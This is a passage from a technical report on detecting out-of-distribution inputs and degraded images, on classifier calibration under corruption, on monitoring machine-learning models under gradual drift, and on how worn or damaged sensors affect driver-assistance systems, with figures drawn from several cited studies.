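Mild degradation is unlikely to meet any of these conditions. Clear air turns to haze gradually, with no gap between them, and ordinary training photographs already include some haze. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data have convenient properties such as gaps. Their definition of learnability also fixes α in advance, which makes some overlapping cases learnable. But "learnable" then means reaching the lowest possible error rate, which is still above zero when there is overlap.

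### New objects with familiar features

Li and colleagues argue that neither MSP nor the Mahalanobis distance measures whether an image comes from a different distribution. MSP measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give, and the Mahalanobis distance measures whether the image's features are far from those seen in training. Training a classifier only to separate known classes does not require it to learn the features that would distinguish an unknown class.

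To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Dogs presumably share the features that distinguish a cat from a truck, such as fur.

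Li and colleagues then measured how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the way detectors use them. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of abnormal images: objects from outside ImageNet's classes, textures, and plants and animals. For each pairing they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both normal and abnormal images. A real detector has no abnormal examples to train on, so they treat the oracle's remaining error, 1 − AUROC, as irreducible. That term is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Even so, the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder collections from normal images. With the largest network, which had trained on internet-scale data, the irreducible error for objects outside ImageNet's classes was still over 5%.

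Real detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they also use irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 feature directions that worked best for each abnormal collection, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the abnormal images to choose those directions, so a designer who doesn't know what will go wrong can't do the same. The choice also didn't transfer to other collections. The best 32 directions for objects outside ImageNet's classes made the detector worse at finding textures, plants and animals.

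MSP has a different weakness, which is that it can mistake normal images for abnormal ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Logit-based methods separated these photographs from abnormal ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also missed over 60% of abnormal images on average across 14 networks, with the threshold set to let 95% of normal images through.

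Low confidence on a cluttered photograph may still be a useful warning if the operator cares more about wrong answers than about unusual inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that, across several types of network, simple probability scores were the best at catching a classifier's ordinary mistakes. MSP can therefore detect errors well even when it detects novelty poorly.

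Li and colleagues also tested several popular remedies. One is to add an "other" class to the training data, so they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another remedy is to train several networks and flag inputs on which they disagree. But the networks disagree less as they get more normal data, even though more pictures of cats and dogs don't make a fox any less unfamiliar to a classifier of cats and dogs.

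Generative models estimate directly how probable an input is among normal data, but a better model of normal data can be a worse detector, because detection also depends on how probable the input is among abnormal data. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and abnormal ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although nearly all inputs around −2 are normal, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its curve centred far below zero, rates higher inputs as more abnormal and achieves 0.92.

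### Red ink and black ink

Detectors can also miss changes that are obvious to a person. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, using only photographs without ink marks on the skin. They then tested whether detectors would flag photographs with ink. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though red ink looks more like a lesion and one would expect it to be harder to detect. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

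The full study covered 40 detection methods and seven benchmarks, drawn from skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial inspection images of pills and metal nuts. On skin photographs with real marks, AUROC was lower when the mark's colour was unlike the lesion's than when it was similar. The average drop was 7.1 percentage points for methods that use features and 1.5 points for methods that use the classifier's output or its last layer before the output. The gap between red and black ink is therefore an extreme case. On images of metal nuts, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples had an AUROC of 0.71 for ink similar in colour to the nut and 0.37 for other ink. The second value is worse than guessing, because the detector usually scored the marked nuts as more normal than the clean ones. The industrial figures are rough, since there were only 16 marked nuts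 and 18 marked pills.

Two further experiments suggest that colour itself causes the difference. In the first, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the colour charts that appear beside some lesions, leaving the texture unchanged, and most methods still did better on charts in lesion-like colours. In the second, they added small squares to chest X-rays. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones when the networks were trained on ordinary X-rays, in which the heart appears bright, but dark squares were easier to detect when the hearts in the training X-rays were artificially darkened. This is strong evidence that the training task matters, because the squares were the same in both cases.

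Anthony and colleagues propose that the scaling by Σ⁻¹ causes the gap. If a change of ink colour moves the features in directions where normal images already vary a lot, the Mahalanobis distance gives it little weight, as with the second feature in the earlier example. In one network, the directions that best distinguished lesion-like ink from other ink tended to have high variance (rank correlation 0.47). Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods. They found those directions using colour charts and tested the fix on ink, so it carried over from one kind of mark to another, but it still required examples of abnormal images. The scaling can't be the whole explanation, because methods that don't use the classifier at all showed a similar average drop of 6.8 points.

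Some of the marks also reduced the classifier's accuracy, purple ink by about 20 percentage points and black ink by about 9. Across colours, the loss of accuracy was only weakly related to how easily the Mahalanobis distance detected the ink, so a hospital could not assume that the marks its detector missed were harmless.

### Flagging or handling mild degradation

Some degraded images do no damage, and flagging them causes needless stops. Li and colleagues argue that for mild covariate shifts, such as noisy images or images from another hospital, many users would prefer a model that handles the change to one that flags it. They also see a conflict between handling shifts and detecting them, because designers try to build networks whose outputs stay the same when an image becomes slightly noisy, while a detector that reads those outputs needs them to change. In one experiment, they trained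 a network to be uncertain about a set of outlier images, a common way to improve detection. Detection improved for most kinds of new object, but accuracy on images with covariate shifts fell by over 10%.

Robustness has limits, however, because fog can hide a truck completely. A robust model gives no warning as that point approaches, so it would be better to pair it with a separate monitor that is sensitive to degradation.

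Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, built such a monitor for object detectors, the models that draw boxes around people, cars and other things in an image. They added a small network that reads features from several layers of an object detector and turns them into a vector z of length 1. To train it, they applied random chains of degradations to clean photographs, for example blur followed by compression. The training pulls together the vectors of two different photographs that went through the same chain and pushes apart those from different chains. What the photographs show is no help in this task, so the vector comes to represent the degradation. The typical vector μ of clean photographs serves as a reference point, and the score is

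score = 1 − z · μ,

which is zero when z and μ point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. An operator sets the alarm threshold using clean images alone.

They tested the monitor on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, with corruptions that partly differed from those used in training. "Missed" in the table below is the share of degraded images that raise no alarm when the threshold flags 5% of clean ones.

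| Monitor | AUROC, mildest level | AUROC, most severe level | Missed, mildest level | Missed, most severe level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an object detector | 0.53 | 0.78 | 90% | 53% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.63 | 0.75 | 80% | 57% |
| Existing image-quality network (ARNIQA) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 56% | 37% |
| Degradation manifold | 0.89 | 0.97 | 26% | 9% |

Most of the improvement over the Mahalanobis distance comes simply from training on degraded images. Becker and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to separate clean images from degraded ones, using the same features and degradations, and its AUROC was 0.85 at the mildest level and 0.90 at the most severe. The manifold is better, but the ordinary classifier is much simpler. Their results also support Li and colleagues' point about conflicting aims. When Becker and colleagues trained one network both to find objects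 and to be sensitive to degradation, it became worse at finding objects, so they used a separate monitor, which adds only 0.67 milliseconds per image.

The averages hide conditions in which detection was close to chance. For one type of blur, the AUROC was 0.48 at the mildest of five levels, 0.62 at the second, 0.85 at the third and almost 1 at the last two. For darkened images, it stayed near 0.5 through the first four levels and then jumped to 0.98. On real photographs of light snow, it was 0.51, rising to 0.81 when the training included artificial weather.

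Many of these misses may be harmless. Across 120 combinations of degradation type and level, the AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the object detector's loss of accuracy, so the degradations that the monitor missed were mostly those that did little damage. The linear correlation was only 0.41, because the damage can keep growing after the AUROC nears its maximum of 1. The score also doesn't reliably measure severity, since for some types of noise and blur it tended to fall as the corruption got worse. Becker and colleagues describe it as a warning of abnormal imaging conditions, not a prediction of errors.

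A false-alarm rate of 5% is also too high if single frames can trigger a warning. At 30 frames per second, it would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms per second in clear air. The monitor scores each frame separately, so a car would have to combine the scores over time, as monitors of whole data streams do, before using them to trigger a fallback.

The system also can't choose the right response from an alarm alone, because that depends on the kind of shift. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) compared detectors' scores for several kinds of abnormal image, including flipped photographs, butterflies and handwritten digits. The scores separated abnormal images from normal ones well, but overlapped heavily between the different kinds of abnormal image. Jaziri and colleagues also prove that if many different inputs share the same score,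 different kinds of shift can produce exactly the same distribution of scores, and no test based on the score alone can distinguish them. The full vector z in Becker and colleagues' monitor retains more information. Severely degraded images formed separate clusters by type of degradation, although the training used no labels for the types.

### Benchmarks built from separate datasets

Many OOD benchmarks take normal images from one dataset and abnormal images from others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, for example, used four collections of small photographs as normal data and grouped the other datasets as near, mid or far by their similarity to the normal one. For convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, scores based on the margin between the leading classes did best on near datasets, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on far ones.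 A detector that does best on a far dataset may therefore do poorly on a subtle change.

Even the near group is a poor guide to partial degradation, because "near" describes how similar two datasets are, not how much information an image has lost. A picture of a house number shows a different subject from a road scene, but the image is intact. These benchmarks therefore don't measure how thick haze must be before a detector raises an alarm, or whether accuracy has already fallen by then. Suppose two detectors both separate road scenes from house numbers perfectly, so each has an AUROC of 1. In thickening haze, one raises an alarm when the camera can still detect a stopped vehicle at 100 m, and the other only when that range has fallen to 40 m. The car described at the start of this report needed 94 m to stop from 108 km/h, so only the first detector would warn it in time.

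Tests with real weather can also leave out mild degradation. For their main results, Becker and colleagues excluded light rain and light snow, and removed ambiguous rain scenes by hand, such as those with only a wet road. This makes the comparison cleaner but removes many of the partly degraded images that are hardest to judge. Their graded COCO tests come closer to what an operator needs, because they record both the monitor's scores and the object detector's accuracy at each level of degradation. But they count an alarm as correct whenever the image is degraded, even if the object detector still finds everything in it. A more useful test would fix the threshold on clear images, show the same scenes in increasing haze, and record whether the alarm comes before the object detector starts to miss objects.

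## Experiments on confidence and monitoring under gradual drift

If a classifier's confidence fell as fast as its accuracy when its images got worse, Chow's rule would make it abstain more often in haze, and nobody would need a separate alarm. Since at least 2019, researchers have tested whether confidence falls this way by distorting images in steps. They have also measured how forecasting models age and built monitors meant to raise an alarm only for harmful changes.

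### Confidence as images get worse

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues distorted test images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the intensity rose.

The usual remedy for an overconfident network is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by one number T before the softmax:

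pₖ = e^(zₖ/T) ÷ (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)).

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a constant T, which engineers choose so that the confidences fit a set of labelled clean images. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, a T of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.94 to 0.74 without changing the predicted class. But T corrects only for the network's overconfidence on clean images. The network is usually more overconfident on corrupted images, so the same T corrects too little.

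The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for four of the methods across all the corrupted versions of each dataset. A quarter of these versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
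| Dropout (averaging runs with random parts of the network switched off) | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble (averaging ten separately trained networks) | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still beat no correction on both image collections, but it helped much less than expected from its results on clean images. On a third dataset, of clicks on online advertisements, it made calibration worse. When Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the categories in the data at random, the median ECE was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without. Ensembles did best on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the benefit of ensembles doesn't seem to come from size alone.

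### What has changed with newer models

Some newer image classifiers are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet. The older networks behaved much as in 2019. The newer ones were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell as the corruption got worse.

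The gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy can shrink while its error rate rises. Suppose a network gets 86% of clean images right with an average confidence of 77%, and 60% of badly corrupted images right with an average confidence of 58%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, but the error rate rises from 14% to 40%. If an engineer had first corrected the underconfidence on clean images by adding 9 points to every confidence score, the gap on clean images would be zero, but the network would be overconfident by 7 points on corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues found this pattern in EVA. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling left its ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than no correction.

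Artificial corruptions may not represent real changes, such as a new scanner in a hospital. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes of equipment, place or population. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles still helped. For a single model, adding a few unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the recalibration data was the most effective step. Better calibration after a shift often meant worse calibration before it, so an operator has to decide which matters more.

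However, pretraining on the right kind of image does not guarantee well-calibrated confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) tested 16 pretrained image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud and other degradations, training only a small classifier on top of each unchanged encoder. On two datasets of ordinary colour images, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023 in clear conditions, and general-purpose encoders had 0.024. At the third grade of cloud, the figures were 0.44 and 0.25. The specialized encoders' features changed less under cloud than those of the general-purpose encoders, but lost just as much of the information the classifier needed. A classifier's confidence is unlikely to fall much when the features it receives hardly change.

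Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for the loss. The ensembles may have done poorly because their members all relied on the same unchanged encoder and could hardly disagree about what it had lost. A third method, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

### Confidence thresholds set on clean images

A deployed system usually abstains when its confidence falls below a single threshold, chosen in good conditions. In the heaviest cloud, the classifiers that Lehmann and colleagues tested still classified nearly every case, although their average accuracy had fallen to 15%. Abstention therefore removed almost none of the errors.

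Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, ran a similar test on Qwen2-VL, a family of small open models that answer questions about images. Each model identified the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options for each, under 19 conditions. A model's confidence was the average probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Ferdous set the confidence threshold so that each model answered 90% of the clean photographs, and did not change it afterwards.

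| Model and condition | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers per 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, clean | 90% | 2% | 2 |
| 2 billion parameters, severe low light | 48% | 12% | 6 |
| 2 billion parameters, severe glare | 65% | 18% | 12 |
| 7 billion parameters, clean | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| 7 billion parameters, severe low light | 39% | 0% | 0 |
| 7 billion parameters, severe glare | 44% | 0% | 0 |

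The larger model abstained more and made no errors, as a designer would want. But it answered only 44 questions, so its true selective risk could still be as high as about 7%. Both models in the table store each parameter in only four bits to save memory. This compression lowered the smaller model's accuracy by just 1.6 points, but it reduced from 0.95 to 0.80 the chance that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one. An engineer who checked only accuracy after compressing the model would have missed that its confidence had become a much worse monitor.

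Asking a model how sure it was worked poorly. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Ferdous reported that the smaller model, uncompressed, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. That paper reports 22% accuracy for the model in severe low light, while *Bigger or Cheaper?* reports 60% for the same model and the same darkening. A difference in how the two papers scored replies that ignored the requested format might explain the gap. At either accuracy, the stated confidence was far too high, but how far accuracy fell is uncertain. These are small models from 2024, and the results may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

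### The claim that 91% of models degrade

Drift in real data tends to be slower than in any of these experiments. A widely repeated claim is that 91% of machine-learning models get worse over time. Fiddler, a company that sells monitoring software, presents this as a general fact in its post *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*. The figure comes from a paper whose tests were much narrower, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022).

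They took 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, closing prices of 11 stocks, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. On each they trained four kinds of model that predict a number, namely ridge regression (a form of linear regression), a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. Each model learned from one year of data and then made predictions for a later period, without retraining. The measure was

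relative error = mean squared error at age t ÷ mean squared error just after training,

and Vela and colleagues repeated the procedure 20,000 times with random training dates and ages. They report "temporal model degradation in 91% of cases", which is about 116 of the 128 pairs of model and dataset.

The study doesn't define how large a rise in error counts as degradation, so a 5% increase and a fivefold one may both be in the 91%. The pairs are also far from independent, since airports and stocks supply 26 of the 32 datasets and bad weather or a market crash affects many of them at once. Squared error can also rise simply because the predicted quantity grows. If a share price doubles and the forecasts are still off by 1% of the price, the squared error quadruples. The study includes no image classifiers, language models or models that somebody maintains, so it can't show what share of deployed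 AI systems degrade or how quickly.

The individual cases are more useful than the percentage. On the same weather data, ridge regression stayed accurate for years, while the neural network did well for about a year and then got much worse. A monitor based only on the weather data would have given the same result for both models. Some errors also rose and fell yearly, including in airport and hospital data with no visible seasons. A model tested in its first spring could look stable and then do badly every winter. Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes, so their results are good evidence that a model can fail while its inputs look unremarkable.

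### Adaptive conformal inference

When the correct answers arrive soon after the predictions, a system can adjust its uncertainty estimates as it runs. One way to do this is adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021. It builds on conformal prediction, which puts an interval around each forecast. To get a 90% interval, an engineer collects the model's past errors, finds the size that 90% of them stay below, and adds and subtracts that size from each new forecast. If the new errors are distributed like the old ones, the truth falls outside the interval 10% of the time, but under drift these misses become more common.

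The adaptive version lets the nominal miss rate α change after every case:

next α = current α + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the truth fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the step size. A miss lowers α, which widens the next interval. A hit raises α slightly, which narrows it.

Suppose a model forecasts the temperature of a tank one hour ahead. Its past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the target miss rate is 0.10 and γ is 0.05. Each miss then lowers α by 0.045, and each hit raises it by 0.005. The process has started to drift, so the errors are now larger.

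| Forecast | α | Interval | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ± 1.64 °C | 2.1 °C | miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | ± 1.92 °C | 0.8 °C | hit |
| 3 | 0.060 | ± 1.88 °C | 2.2 °C | miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | ± 2.43 °C | 2.0 °C | hit |
| 5 | 0.020 | ± 2.33 °C | | |

The original interval would have missed the fourth value. If α drops below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, and if it rises above 1, the interval is empty and always misses. So α always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over n forecasts gives

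average miss rate = target + (first α − last α) ÷ (γn).

After 1,000 forecasts with these settings, the average miss rate is therefore within 0.95 ÷ 50, or about 2 percentage points, of the target. This bound holds for any kind of drift because it requires no assumptions about the data.

This coverage holds only as a long-run average, though, so very wide intervals in clear air can offset many misses from narrow intervals in haze. The method also doesn't raise an alarm unless an operator sets a fault threshold for α or for the interval's width. A wide interval shows the uncertainty but may be useless to a controller that has to choose one valve setting.

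Every update needs the correct answer, or label, for an earlier forecast. For the tank, the label arrives after an hour. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud detection and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. A camera on a car never receives labels for most of its frames. If a system makes 1,000 predictions a day, labels take 30 days, and a sudden shift raises the miss rate from 10% to 25%, the system will produce 7,500 misses instead of 3,000 before the first label from after the shift arrives.

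### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Without labels, an easy way to monitor a model is to compare new inputs with old ones, but this produces many unnecessary alarms. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues of deployed supply-chain models, in which every test for a changed distribution was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. Three newer approaches try to link the alarm to accuracy.

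Amoukou and colleagues proposed a monitor in 2024 that uses a learned error estimator. Engineers first record where the main model is right and wrong on labelled data, then train a second model to predict those errors from the input. In operation, the second model estimates the error on each new case, and the monitor raises an alarm when the estimates rise by more than chance would explain. For the earlier vision model that was less accurate at night, the average estimated error rises from 3.8% to 11% when night images go from 10% to 50% of the total. That increase should trigger the alarm, but images from a new road should not if the model is just as accurate there. The method is less reliable on input unlike anything in the labelled data, such as corroded parts when all the labelled parts were silver, because the estimator hasn't been trained on similar cases either.

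Prinster and colleagues (2025) use weighted conformal martingales, which work like a series of bets that errors have become worse. The monitor ranks each new case's error score among the old ones and converts the rank into a number p, which is small if the score is unusually high. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each case by, for example, 2(1 − p). This factor averages 1 if nothing has changed, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, by the same argument that limits false alarms in CUSUM. If p is 0.1 for every case, the factor is 1.8 and the stake passes 100 after eight cases.

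The weights are meant to stop mild covariate shift from triggering the alarm. If night images are now five times as common, each old night image counts five times as much in the ranking, so large errors at night are no longer surprising. If the stake still grows, either the correct labels for given inputs have changed, or the inputs have changed too much for weighting to help. But the vision model makes almost three times as many errors when half the images come from the night, and a correctly weighted monitor would not raise the alarm because the old data account for the rise. "Harmful" here means unexplained by the old data, which is not what an operator would assume. Scores that measure the model's actual errors require labels, while scores that use only inputs and predictions can't detect a change in the labels alone.

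In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues published D3M, a disagreement monitor that needs no labels after training. They train the last layer of the classifier to produce a range of plausible outputs instead of one. To calibrate the monitor, they draw a batch of normal inputs, sample many alternative sets of predictions for it, and record the largest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the deployed model. They repeat this to get a normal range for that maximum. In operation, the monitor computes the maximum for each new batch and raises an alarm if it is higher than, for example, 90% of the maximums recorded during calibration.

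They tested it on three shifts known to reduce accuracy, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on normal data. The table gives the share of batches on which each monitor raised an alarm. The other two monitors are Detectron, which retrains models to disagree, and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance.

| Shift | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Mahalanobis variant, 50 cases |
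|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease data from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% | 66% |
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% | 89% |

D3M was no better than Detectron on most of these tests, but it takes less computation to run and doesn't need the training data once deployed. Its results on the heart data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 cases. A 10% false-alarm rate is high for continuous use, since a monitor that checks one batch an hour would average 2.4 false alarms a day. On hospital records that changed over several years with little effect on the model's accuracy, D3M raised few alarms, as intended.

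A monitor that uses only a model's inputs and outputs cannot detect a change in the correct labels when the inputs stay the same. Solozobov confirmed this on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, a lending platform, by altering only the relation between applications and defaults. Four signals, based on the model's inputs, scores, confidence and uncertainty, did not change, although they did respond to changes in the applications themselves. In the later years, however, ordinary drift since the reference period had already pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum, so it could not register further changes.

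### Tests on tabular foundation models

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea of disagreement to tabular foundation models, networks that receive a table of labelled examples together with new rows and predict the missing labels without further training. Its monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the network to change its predictions on a new batch while keeping its predictions correct on a small labelled set of normal rows. When the new batch is also normal, changing its predictions makes those on the labelled rows less accurate. This happens less with an unfamiliar batch, so CALD raises an alarm when predictions on the labelled rows stay accurate.

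They ran CALD on two such models, TabPFN and TabICL, with 14 shifts and batches of 128 rows, aiming for 5% false alarms on unshifted data. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 points. The table shows selected results as the share of batches that raised an alarm, with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for comparison.

| Shift | Change in accuracy (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | MSP |
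|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% | 36% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | −4.5 | 73% | 3% | 37% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | −8.9 | 19% | 100% | 97% |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% | 74% |
| Covertype (forest types) | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 7 "benign" shifts | | 53% | 43% | 55% |
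| Average of all 7 harmful shifts | | 77% | 95% | 95% |

Accuracy rose under two of the shifts. CALD correctly ignored the larger of them, while MSP raised an alarm on every batch. On the other, the diabetes data, CALD raised an alarm on nearly every batch although accuracy rose slightly. Averaged over all the shifts, CALD on TabICL detected as much harm as MSP with somewhat fewer unnecessary alarms. This is a modest gain over MSP, which requires no retraining.

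The scoring also treats a 4.5-point loss of accuracy as "benign" and rewards a monitor for not raising an alarm, even though that loss more than doubles the errors of a model that was 96% accurate. Many operators would want some of the CALD alarms that were scored as false, such as those on the bank data.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the retraining speed for each dataset using known shifted data, which a real operator would not have, so their guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover the reported figures. They say a fixed speed gave similar average detection. Their proof that CALD detects harm applies only to extreme shifts, and the condition it requires held on none of the ten benchmarks where they checked it.

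### A satellite monitor under blur and banding

The tests of Mousist's satellite monitor come closer to gradual drift because they used the same images under steadily worse conditions. The model estimated how much of each image was covered by each of six surface types. One test added vertical stripes (banding) and the other added blur. Each used 135 image patches at six levels, from clean to heavily degraded, for 810 evaluations per test. The monitor did not reset its CUSUMs between levels, and it permanently switched off an estimate after that estimate's first alarm.

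The table shows the degradation level, from 1 to 5, at which each alarm went off, and the average error in percentage points on clean images and at level 5.

| Estimate | Banding: alarm | Banding: error | Blur: alarm | Blur: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice and snow | level 2 | 2.68 → 20.31 | level 1 | 2.68 → 2.45 |
| Land | level 4 | 18.34 → 25.06 | level 3 | 18.34 → 19.85 |
| Cloud shadow | level 5 | 4.82 → 6.53 | level 3 | 4.82 → 5.32 |
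| Water | none | 6.03 → 5.64 | level 1 | 6.03 → 9.74 |
| Clouds | none | 12.82 → 14.99 | level 2 | 12.82 → 13.41 |
| Cloud shadow over water | none | 0.69 → 0.66 | none | 0.69 → 0.70 |

The alarm for ice and snow under banding came three levels before the end, and the error eventually grew more than sevenfold. Mousist gives no errors for the intermediate levels, so it is unknown whether the alarm came before the error grew. Of the estimates that the monitor switched off under blur, only the one for water had become worse by more than two points.

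The monitor was also slow in at least one case. Its alarm for land under banding came at the 565th image, 430 images after the banding began, and an agent relying on that estimate would have had no warning until then.

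## Tests of vehicles and robots with degraded sensors

Most of the experiments so far scored a single model on a set of images or a table of data. A car may combine a camera with a radar, track objects over many frames, and apply separate rules about when to brake. These parts can make up for a poor signal or turn a modest change in it into a complete failure, and only tests of the whole machine can show which happens.

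### Reproducing wear and bad repairs

In December 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a study of sensors that get worse over a car's life. Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) looked at lasting damage such as grime, scratches, tree sap and poor bodywork repairs. They left out rain and difficult lighting because those are temporary.

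The researchers from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute looked for damaged parts in repair shops and junkyards, then imitated the damage on small plastic panels that they could place in front of any sensor. They ran static tests of many materials, kept those with large and distinct effects, and made each at three levels of severity.

| Sensor | Material on the panel | What increased with severity |
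|---|---|---|
| Radar | Blacktop sealer | Thickness |
| Radar | Steel-reinforced epoxy | Thickness |
| Radar | Clear epoxy | Thickness |
| Radar | Body filler over metal mesh | Amount of filler over the mesh |
| Radar | Spruce needles | Number of needles |
| Camera and lidar | Sandblasting | 1, 5 or 10 passes |
| Camera and lidar | Shellac | 3, 6 or 12 coats |
| Camera and lidar | Film from plastic fumes | Amount of plastic heated |
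| Camera and lidar | Clear sealant | Thickness or texture |
| Camera and lidar | Tint | Number or darkness of the films |

The body filler and mesh represent a bad bumper repair or grime trapped behind the bumper, where no driver would see it. Sandblasting represents heavy pitting and scratches, and the sealant represents tree sap. "High severity" in these tests means more material or more passes of the sandblaster, not necessarily a worse signal.

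### Radar strength and radar position

For the sensor tests, the researchers put four radars, four lidars (which measure distance with laser light) and two cameras on the roof of a 2010 Chevrolet Impala. They drove it towards and away from a second Impala, sometimes weaving as they approached, while satellite positioning recorded both cars' positions to within about 10 cm.

At 13 m, the most expensive lidar normally received 2,050 points from the other car, but only 62 when it was behind the most heavily sandblasted panel. Shellac at any severity stopped a widely used automotive camera from identifying the other car at all in three of the four driving manoeuvres. Most of the other materials didn't change the camera's maximum range.

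The radar results are more puzzling. One measure of a radar echo is the radar cross-section, which expresses how large a reflector the object appears to be. For one short-range radar, a medium layer of filler and mesh lowered the average cross-section of the target car from about −6 to −18 decibels, a sixteenfold drop. A light covering of spruce needles raised it to about +8 decibels. Stowe and colleagues suggest that some materials block the weak reflections, so that only the strong ones remain in the average. (Their percentages for these changes are best ignored. One is a decrease of 109%, which is impossible for a physical strength and suggests that they took percentages of decibels.)

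The target's measured position changed less than the strength of its echo. This is expected, because a radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, which does not depend on the echo's strength. An engineer who checked only position might conclude that a radar was working properly when it was close to losing the target.

The position results may also look better than they should. For sensors that output raw points, the researchers used the satellite data to pick out the points that belonged to the other car. A car on the road has to find those points without that data, and Stowe and colleagues acknowledge that using it could have hidden some of the damage.

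A sensor can also be wrong when nothing is blocking it. The researchers moved a camera from one sedan to another of similar size without recalibrating it. The windscreen angle differed by a few degrees and the mounting height by a few centimetres. The camera still detected a stationary car and gave coordinates in the usual form, but they were a few metres from the car's true position.

### Emergency braking in three production cars

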